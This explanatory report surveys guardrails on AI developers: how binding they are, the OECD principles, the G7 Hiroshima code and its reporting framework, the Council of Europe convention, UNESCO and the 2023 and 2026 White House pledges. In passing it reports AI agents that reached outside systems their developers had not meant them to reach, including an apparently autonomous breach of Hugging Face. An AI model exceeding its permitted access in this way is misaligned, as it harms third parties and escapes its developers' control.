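# Guardrails for AI Developers and the Norms Behind Them

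## What guardrails are meant and what makes a norm binding

Guardrails for AI developers are limits, duties and checks on the companies that build AI systems. They cover what a company may build, what it has to test, how it protects its models and whom it tells when something goes wrong. International bodies, governments, campaign groups and the companies themselves have all written such guardrails. *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Gasser, 2024) pointed to hundreds of sets of ethics principles and, in the United States and Europe alone, hundreds of bills. Some of these texts are legally binding, many are not, and a few that began as voluntary promises have since become binding.

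The same test can appear in a principle, a pledge, a standard or a law, even in identical words, but the consequences for a company that skips it differ. Suppose a company tests each new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and holds the model back if it could. Ministers at an international summit can adopt this as a principle about managing serious risks before deployment. A company can promise it to a government in a signed pledge. Engineers on a standards committee can write out how to run the test and what records to keep. A legislature can make it a condition of sale, much as the EU AI Act attaches pre-market duties and possible fines to high-risk systems. Other measures fall in between. A US presidential order of 2026 asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release, as CBS News reported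 in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the scheme is voluntary.

### Filters in products and duties on developers

Engineers usually use "guardrail" to mean a filter inside a product. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reserves the term for mechanisms that act while a system is running and that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape what it does. In Koch's example, an AI agent buys supplies for a company, and a guardrail stops any order above 5,000 euros until a person approves it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a filter that masks personal details in a customer database before they reach the language model.

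Lawyers and officials tend to use the word "guardrails" differently. The ten "mandatory guardrails" that the Australian government proposed in September 2024 were, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes them, duties of testing, transparency and accountability for organisations that develop and deploy high-risk AI. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger (2024), in *Guardrails*, extend the image of the highway barrier to all outside influences on a human decision, including laws and social norms. This report is about guardrails on developers, so it covers filters only where a rule requires a company to install them.

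Koch explains well why duties on developers are hard to turn into filters. A rule works as a filter when the software can observe the relevant facts before it acts, when the rule leaves little to judgement, and when a later review would come too late. "Send orders only to approved suppliers" meets these conditions, but "Rank suppliers fairly" does not, so Koch assigns it to designers, auditors and human reviewers. Koch proposes this as a design method and has yet to try it on live systems. Koch also warns that an organisation can satisfy a management standard while its deployed agent still lacks meaningful controls at run time. Testing for dangerous capabilities happens earlier, before the model has any public users, and the company's managers then decide whether to release it.

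### Kinds of developer guardrail

What people ask of developers falls into roughly seven kinds, which overlap at the edges.

- Bans and red lines rule out a system or a use whatever the safeguards. Some US cities ban facial recognition, to take an example from Gasser; a ban on training models to design pathogens would fall on developers directly.
- Risk assessment and testing oblige a company to look for dangers and act on what it finds, as in the biological weapons test.
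- Security rules protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a developer might restrict which employees can read the files and log every access.
- Disclosure means publishing what the developer knows, for instance the results of safety tests alongside a new model.
- Incident reporting covers what goes wrong later: a company whose model breaks into an outside computer system tells a regulator within a fixed number of days.
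- Outside checks put testing or auditing in the hands of people who do not work for the company. Six large AI companies promised the White House third-party evaluations in September 2026, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- Whistleblower protection stops an employer from dismissing an engineer who tells the authorities that the company skipped a test.

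Several of these exist mainly to make the others work. A duty to test does little if nobody outside the company can find out whether the test took place. In the same week as the White House promise, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the company emails behind the story, which Duball summarises, the testing lacked adequate security checks, and outsiders learned of this from the newspaper after the breach.

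Gasser instead sorts AI norms by what they do. Constraining norms, such as bans and pre-market duties, limit development and use. Enabling norms permit or promote AI, for example through subsidies or regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can lawfully test a product without meeting every rule that would otherwise apply. Levelling norms, such as disclosure rules and AI lessons in schools, narrow the gap in knowledge between technology companies and everyone else. Most guardrails for developers are constraining norms, while disclosure and incident reporting rules are mostly levelling norms. Lawmakers can use enabling norms to give companies some legal reassurance in return for accepting a constraint.

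### Soft law, hard law and the three scales

A norm is a shared expectation about how an actor ought to behave, whether or not a law enforces it. Soft law consists of written norms that no court or regulator can enforce directly, such as principles, pledges and voluntary codes. Hard law, such as statutes and ratified treaties, is legally binding and carries sanctions. The border between the two is blurry, and *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces it with three scales. The paper is about relations between states, but its scales also suit rules for companies.

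Obligation is how firmly a rule binds in law. Precision is how exactly it specifies the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to outsiders, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each can be high while the others are low.

Suppose ten companies sign this pledge: "We will test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, by the method in Annex A, at least 30 days before release." They state that the pledge has no legal force, so obligation is low. The wording leaves little to argue about, so precision is high. Nobody outside the companies interprets or applies it, so delegation is low. Small changes to the pledge, or to the document around it, would change these levels a lot.

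| Version of the testing rule | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Similar case in Abbott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration that developers should "act responsibly" | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 |
| The signed pledge, with its annex | Low | High | Low | Technical standards; Helsinki Final Act of 1975 |
| The same sentence in a binding agreement, with no outside body to apply it | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
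| A statute that demands "adequate testing" and leaves the meaning to courts | High | Low | High | Early European competition rules |
| The same sentence in a statute, with a regulator and courts | High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property |

For Abbott and colleagues a rule counts as hard when at least obligation and delegation are high. Loose wording is then no great weakness, because judges and regulators supply the detail over the years, as they did with the US Sherman Antitrust Act. Loose wording without a court is another matter. The actors whose conduct the rule is supposed to govern end up interpreting it themselves. (Abbott and colleagues also use "soft" more widely than is usual, to take in binding treaties that are too vague or too weakly supervised to apply as law.)

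Drafters can weaken an obligation inside a text that looks binding. The UN climate convention requires states to act, but only after they have considered their own development priorities. Under the International Monetary Fund's articles, members have only to "endeavor" to follow certain policies. "Appropriate measures", a common phrase in AI principles, has a similar effect. Other texts are not presented as legally binding at all. President Trump described the September 2026 promise by the six companies as "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. That promise ranks low on the obligation scale, because Abbott and colleagues treat a legal obligation as different in kind from one that rests on morality alone. Precision cannot be scored when a text is unpublished. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models,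 the most capable general-purpose models of their time, in August 2026, but a month later it had still not published the text, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether harder rules produce more of it. A precise rule does not always restrain people more than a vague one. In their example, on a road where people normally drive at 50 miles per hour, a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down, but a limit of 55 will not.

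There are also decent reasons to prefer soft law. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) observe that states, firms and activists often choose it even when hard law is available. For AI, the usual reason is speed. In the World Bank paper *Global Trends in AI Governance*, Appaya and Ng (2024) credit soft law with adaptability and warn that hard law can go out of date and costs a great deal to implement. But they criticize soft law for stating only high-level principles and giving nobody definite rights or responsibilities.

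### How a norm spreads without a court

The scales do not explain why anyone would follow a rule that no court enforces. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, propose a life cycle of norms to explain this. They define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The conduct people expect therefore depends on whether the actor is, for example, a doctor, a liberal state or, by extension, a responsible AI company.

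A norm emerges when people with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, set out to persuade others. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they usually also need to get the norm into a set of rules, which defines what counts as a violation.

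If a norm's advocates win over enough states, it reaches a tipping point and then cascades. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the eight decades up to 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. During the cascade, governments adopt the norm with little pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to belong and to think well of themselves. In the final stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and professional training and no longer debate it. Many norms never get that far. The temperance movement stalled, even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

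It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI companies. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states, a figure that means little in an industry with a handful of frontier developers. Their idea of a critical state, one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, seems more useful. French and British support for the ban on land mines in 1997 was so important because both countries made them. A norm of testing for dangerous capabilities likewise depends on the companies with the most dangerous models. The land mine norm spread even though the United States stayed out of the treaty, but that offers little reassurance about AI, where one untested model could do the harm.

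Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that when an actor breaks a norm, its attempts to justify itself are evidence that the norm exists. The United States kept explaining why it had to go on using mines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if it recognised no norm against them. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a model without the expected tests and then publishes its excuses confirms that the expectation exists.

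### Routes from soft to hard

Hardening is the process by which a soft norm gains legal or practical force. There are six main routes.

- Legislators copy the voluntary text, or its substance, into a statute.
- A statute creates a safe harbour, which protects or eases the position of developers who follow a named standard or code.
- A law holds a company to its own published promise, so that the company picks the words and the state punishes the breach.
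- A buyer or lender writes the norm into a contract, as government agencies can when they procure software.
- States turn the norm into a treaty and then apply it to companies through their own laws.
- Someone sues a developer, and the court uses the norm to judge whether the developer took reasonable care.

Contracts can also make norms binding. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment began as internal documents, but Abbott and colleagues note that they become legally binding once the Bank incorporates them in a loan agreement. Something similar has happened in Australia. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) describe in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* how the government dropped its ten mandatory guardrails in December 2025, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Yet the government's plan for its own public service requires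 contractors to disclose where they use AI and to accept responsibility for it, according to the law firm White & Case in *Australia launches new AI guidance*. Suppliers that want government work therefore have duties that those serving private customers can avoid.

### Who writes the norms

No single authority oversees these norms. Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, calls this polycentric governance, a term from the political economist Elinor Ostrom for arrangements with many overlapping centres of decision. Four communities write most of the norms, and each influences developers in a different way.

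International bodies have the weakest direct authority over AI developers. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, not private companies, as Johnson and Bowman (2021) stress in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. But these bodies can supply wording that governments reuse. The G20 countries, for example, adopted AI principles in June 2019 that drew heavily on those the OECD had released a month earlier. Technical standards bodies also have little direct authority, because following a standard is optional until a law incorporates it, though a company may comply anyway to ease trade or protect its reputation.

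Governments can fine a company, keep its product off the market or refuse to buy from it, but they struggle to agree to use these powers. Gasser argues that rivalry between the United States, Europe and China shapes which limits each will accept. Duball found the US Congress at an impasse and the president opposed to federal legislation.

Companies have the most immediate control, since they own the models and employ the people who would run the tests. Appaya and Ng accept that self-governance can change practice directly when a firm builds it into its business, but they also warn of "ethics-washing", the adoption of principles for show. Companies also influence the rules that others make. They lobby legislatures, and they can afford the fees that some standards bodies charge to participate. Johnson and Bowman fear that these fees shut out those with less money.

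Civil society, meaning campaign groups, academics and professional associations, cannot fine a developer or hold back a model. Its members use persuasion and publicity, usually aimed at governments, though Finnemore and Sikkink mention activists who pressed McDonald's directly over its sandwich packaging. They can also sue. After the Hugging Face breach, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in California under a state computer fraud law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence.

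## Principles from international bodies: the OECD, the G7 code of conduct, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are the oldest of the international texts still in wide use. The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries that compiles statistics and gives policy advice. It has no power over companies and little over its members, but a European law that carries fines now contains a lightly edited sentence from the principles.

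### The OECD principles

In 2018 the OECD convened more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and a committee of government delegates then settled the text of the principles. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as an OECD Recommendation. Recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering countries to do their utmost to carry them out. Forty-two countries adhered at the start, including six non-members, among them Argentina and Brazil. When ministers revised the text in May 2024, the OECD counted 47 adherents, including the EU. China was not one of them, although it had backed the G20 version.

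Five principles apply to "AI actors", a group that takes in developers as well as the businesses that use their systems.

- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- They should let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the output.
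- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, and should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks even under foreseeable misuse.
- The organisations behind a system should answer for how it works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks at every stage.

Five further recommendations are for governments and concern matters such as research funding and skills.

In 2024, after chatbots had reached the general public, ministers revised the principles to add material on misinformation, the environment and responsible business conduct. The most concrete addition for developers is that there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. A company that lets an AI agent work on its own servers would therefore need some means of stopping it. The principle does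 not specify who may stop the system, how quickly the mechanism has to work or whether anyone has to test it.

### One definition in three texts

The Recommendation's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect so far than any other part of it. The OECD wrote the first version in 2019 and replaced it in November 2023. In 2024, the EU's legislators used the new version in the AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation of 46 states, used it in a treaty.

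| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | the same | the same | the same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| How it works | nothing | it "infers", from its input, how to generate outputs | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
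| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 | "may" in place of "can" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | the 2019 wording | as OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness | nothing | systems vary in it "after deployment" | a system "may exhibit" it | as OECD 2023 |

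The Council of Europe copied almost all of the OECD's definition of an AI system, and its explanatory report cites the OECD text as the source. It changed "can" to "may", which makes no obvious difference.

The EU made a more important change. The OECD version mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a separate sentence, as qualities that vary between AI systems, but EU legislators moved both into the definition itself. Autonomy therefore became part of the legal test, and according to a recital it means some degree of independence from human involvement. Adaptiveness stayed optional because the word "may" precedes it. A payroll program that applies a tax table typed in by accountants falls outside the definition, since it only carries out rules that people wrote. A program that has learned from old invoices to spot fraud is covered, even if it learns nothing more after its sale.

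The EU and the OECD evidently followed each other's work while drafting their definitions of an AI system. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, borrowed "human-defined objectives" from the 2019 OECD text but added a list of programming techniques and the word "content". The OECD added "content" two and a half years later, by which time generative AI had made the omission look odd. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" five months before the OECD adopted the same phrases. The EU dropped its list of techniques in the process.

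The definition's wording is about as precise in the Act as in the Recommendation, but the Act ranks much higher on the scales of obligation and delegation. A company whose product meets the definition faces no consequences under the Recommendation. Under the Act, it may owe legal duties and face fines, and regulators and the EU's Court of Justice decide doubtful cases.

Only the definition became law in this way, and it determines which products a law covers, not what their makers have to do. It is also very broad, covering spam filters as well as frontier models. The OECD had no comparable provisions for the developers of the most capable models, so EU legislators had to write a second definition, of "general-purpose AI models", and add a compute threshold for the riskiest of them.

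### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 has written a voluntary code of conduct specifically for those developers. The group's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, they began the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October 2023 the leaders published the code, which lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

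1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before release and afterwards, using both internal and independent external testing. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once the system is in use, and make it possible for outsiders to report them.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses, with a transparency report for every significant new release.
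4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics.
5. Write, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Secure model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, including against insiders.
7. Label AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks.
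9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action lists dangers that developers should look for. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Much of the list resembles one in a pledge that leading US companies gave the White House three months earlier.

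The eleven actions include most kinds of developer guardrail, but not whistleblower protection. The closest the code comes to a red line is the preamble's statement that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks" to safety. It does not list forbidden systems. Almost every action includes the word "appropriate", which leaves the choice of measures to the company. The code is therefore more precise than a declaration that developers should "act responsibly", but less precise than a pledge with a written test method. Obligation is low, and in 2023 there was no delegation, because nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed the code.

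At a meeting in Trento in March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the G7 code of conduct, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* (2024). The OECD wrote a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and launched it on 7 February 2025.

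*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough outside study of the result. Most of the team are from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research and advocacy organisations. The framework's original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, from risk evaluation to "advancing human and global interests". Organisations answered in their own words and at any length, and the OECD published the answers in full. An organisation is eligible only if it comes from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or a state that adheres to the OECD principles, which excludes the large Chinese developers.

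The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists only three checks on a report: that the organisation comes from an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Staff do not assess the substance. An organisation can lose its listing if it gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report, but someone outside the OECD would have to discover that. OpenAI had had a report on the public register since April 2025, but the ignored staff warnings came to light only when the New York Times reported them.

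### Who filed

Twenty-five organisations filed reports in 2025. CADE named ten large companies as having promised to take part in the first cycle. All ten filed that year, with Amazon last, at the end of October. The OECD's register lists 35 more reports in 2026, up to 19 November.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
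| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Very probably |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

The page counts come from an annex by Bogen and colleagues. Google's 2026 entry is only probable, because the register lists a US organisation without a name, as it does for Google's 2025 report.

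The pledges in the table date from the launch of a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) announced then that more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, but only about 20 had done so by late November. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, among them Amazon and the Japanese investor and telecoms group SoftBank, had not filed a new report for more than twelve months. That is also a ground for delisting under the OECD's rules, but their old reports were still on the register.

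Growth in participation in 2026 came mostly from organisations that do not build frontier models. Ten of these were French, up from none in 2025, including the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelancing platform Malt. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Japan, which began the process, had supplied nine of the first 24 reports. Requests from a company's own government seem to influence participation more than the code does. Meta and xAI have faced no visible consequence for not taking part.

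It is hard to tell whether companies that file Hiroshima reports behave more safely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, counts this reporting as one of 37 indicators. Six of the nine companies could have filed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, and they got the three best overall grades (C+, C and C). Of the three that did not, Meta got a D+, and xAI and Mistral failed. But a single indicator can have changed those grades only slightly, and companies with large safety teams are likely both to score well and to have staff available to complete the reports. The index also found, more generally, that public statements on safety by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to what they do.

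### What the reports contain

A preparatory school in South Korea filed in both years, as did a small German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI, which used its report to describe the advice it gives clients. The framework is for "advanced" AI systems, but Bogen and colleagues note that the OECD defines these in much the same terms as any AI system, so no capability threshold separates frontier developers from everyone else.

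Of the first 24 reports, 13 described practices across the whole organisation, 10 mixed company policy with material on particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. A reader comparing how two developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons may therefore find a company-wide policy in one report and a link to a model's documentation in the other. A third of the reports relied heavily on links, and the linked pages can change.

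Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but seldom gave results, such as error rates, or separated what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many questions took the form "does your organisation do X?", which companies could answer with a yes and some supporting prose. More surprisingly, some of the foundation model developers, which face the most scrutiny and have the staff to answer at length, gave less detail than others and pointed to documents they had already published. Anthropic's submission, at ten pages, was among the shortest. Length alone proves little, though, because a short report may link to a long safety document.

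The official reading was more favourable. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the reports for the OECD, and the press release, reprinted by the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, credited many organisations with increasingly sophisticated methods for evaluating risk. Both readings can be right, because a company may have good methods but describe them in a way that outsiders cannot check. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, highlighted the OECD analysis's emphasis on EU legislation as a source of companies' approach to AI governance. If EU legislation does have this influence, some of what companies report under the voluntary code may be work they do because of a binding law.

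Readers want reports they can compare, but the companies that file them have reasons to resist. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, whose work Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections when they proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Companies with weak practices benefit when reports are hard to compare, because the weaknesses don't show. It also means that strong practices earn little credit, which may be why fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed by the end of 2025.

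The revised questionnaire deals with part of this. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, and that organisations answer according to their role as model developers, application developers or users of other companies' systems. The change makes it possible to count answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that filed between June and September build or use AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 report specific ways of identifying agents' risks, but only eight describe assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. That last figure is probably the most useful the exercise has produced, because several of the security incidents of 2026 involved agents that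 reached outside systems their developers had not meant them to reach.

It is still a count of what organisations report about themselves. OECD staff still do not check the substance of the reports. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended showing which parts of a report an independent auditor had reviewed. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

### The Council of Europe convention

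The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding treaty on AI. Countries from outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations, and the convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

A state that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, but it takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies and the treaty enters into force. According to the Council of Europe, its AI convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its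 consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. There are fifteen signatories, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four of them ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely because it normally requires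 the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and President Trump has said that he opposes robust regulation of AI.

The convention requires states to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. States must provide for transparency, oversight, accountability and remedies, and adopt measures to assess and reduce risks. They must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

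How far the convention applies to private developers depends on a choice Article 3 gives each state. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The Dutch database records three declarations so far. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The EU will apply the convention through the AI Act.

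The EU's choice adds no new duties for a developer that sells in Europe, but it slightly limits what the EU itself can do. Once the convention is in force, the EU would breach a treaty if its legislators cut the AI Act back too far. However, the convention's wording leaves them plenty of room, and no court is charged with enforcing it. The parties will report to one another in a conference. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation is high while precision and delegation are low, which leaves interpretation largely to the states.

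The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers largely train frontier models, secure their weights and decide whether to release them during this exempt period. The Hiroshima code covers these decisions far better, although it is not binding.

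The Council of Europe also deals directly with companies. In October 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026).

### UNESCO and the United Nations

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. All 193 of its then member states, including China, approved it, giving it much wider backing than the OECD principles. The Recommendation is not binding and is addressed mainly to governments. It is blunter than the OECD text in a few places, stating that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

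Developers are most likely to encounter UNESCO's Recommendation when they sell AI systems to public bodies. UNESCO has turned it into an ethical impact assessment, a set of questions for public bodies to work through before they buy a system. A company that wants the contract may have to supply the answers. Eight companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce, also signed an agreement with UNESCO in February 2024 to build the Recommendation's principles into their work, though the agreement created no regulator or fines.

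The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI. The panel's reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel cannot compel a company to hand over test results. Neither body changes anything for developers in the short run. If governments came to accept the panel's judgement on which capabilities are dangerous, a regulator could eventually cite it against a company that had failed to test for them.

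### Whether such texts guide anyone

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives a novice modest help in making a biological weapon. Under the OECD principles, the question is whether the risk is "unreasonable". The UNESCO Recommendation calls for the company to assess the risk and prevent harm. The Council of Europe convention, even if it were in force, would put its duties on the state and probably would not apply to the model before release. The Hiroshima code addresses the case most directly, since it names biological weapons and calls for independent testing and mitigation. But none of the four sets a level of help at which the company should withhold the model, so two companies could get the same test result, make opposite decisions about release, and both truthfully report that they follow the code.

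Critics are right that these texts are too vague for decisions of this kind, which matter most at the frontier. Defenders usually answer that the texts were never meant to decide cases, and that their value lies in giving lawmakers, companies and researchers a shared vocabulary so that later, more binding rules fit together. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe companies unsure which of many principles, frameworks and standards to follow. They count the alignment of national policy with international principles as one form of "regulatory interoperability", meaning deliberate consistency between sets of rules, and expect it to ease trade and lower barriers for new companies.

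The history of the OECD's definition of AI supports this reply. Without that definition, the EU and the Council of Europe might well have defined AI in incompatible ways, and a company would have had to work out whether its product counted as AI under each one. California's legislature adopted a closely related definition in 2024.

Apart from the definition of an AI system, the vocabulary is much less shared than its defenders suggest. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an interview-based review of the Hiroshima reports, found that organisations often use terms like "safety" and "robustness" in different senses, and proposed a common glossary. The OECD's fourth principle rests on these words. Nobody has had to agree on what "robust" means, because getting it wrong has no consequences. Legislators did have to agree on what an AI system was, because a statute needs a scope, and they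 argued over single words until they had a definition a court could use.

A glossary might help a little, but the tick-boxes in the new questionnaire will probably help more, because a company answering yes or no to a narrow question cannot substitute its own meaning so easily. The tick-boxes can also make a non-binding norm more precise without reopening negotiations among dozens of governments.

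Shared wording is also harder to update. The OECD could replace its definition in 2023 because little law yet depended on it. If AI agents or some later kind of system makes the definition look dated again, the OECD can issue another version within months, but changing the AI Act requires new legislation and changing the convention requires the agreement of its parties.

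## Two White House pledges, 2023 and 2026

Three months before the G7 published the Hiroshima code, seven American AI companies made similar promises to President Biden's White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In September 2026, five of those sixteen, along with Elon Musk's xAI, made a second, much shorter pledge to President Trump. Neither pledge carries a penalty for breaking it. Researchers have already checked what the signatories did about the first pledge, and their findings help in judging the second.

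### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments, under the headings of safety, security and trust.

1. Test models before major public releases, using both staff and outside experts. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and social risks such as bias.
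2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies. Each company agrees to set up or join a forum for this.
3. Protect unreleased model weights by storing them securely, limiting access to staff whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example through bounties.
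5. Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and tools that let people check whether a company's system made something.
6. Publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on social risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

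Breaches of some of these commitments are much easier to identify than others. A company that lets any engineer copy its unreleased weights has plainly broken the third, but the seventh commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is so vague that a breach would be hard to show. The companies also promised to report their safety evaluations, so far as disclosure is responsible, but not to hold back a new model if they find that it gives real help with a biological weapon.

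*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three rounds of signatories to the 2023 pledge. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

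The White House changed which models the pledge covered between the first two rounds. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, for which it gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. A company slightly behind the leader could read this as excluding everything it made. The September text instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best, so Cohere would be committed to testing each new flagship even if OpenAI stayed well ahead. Neither version covers another model that is slightly weaker than the best one but nearly as dangerous.

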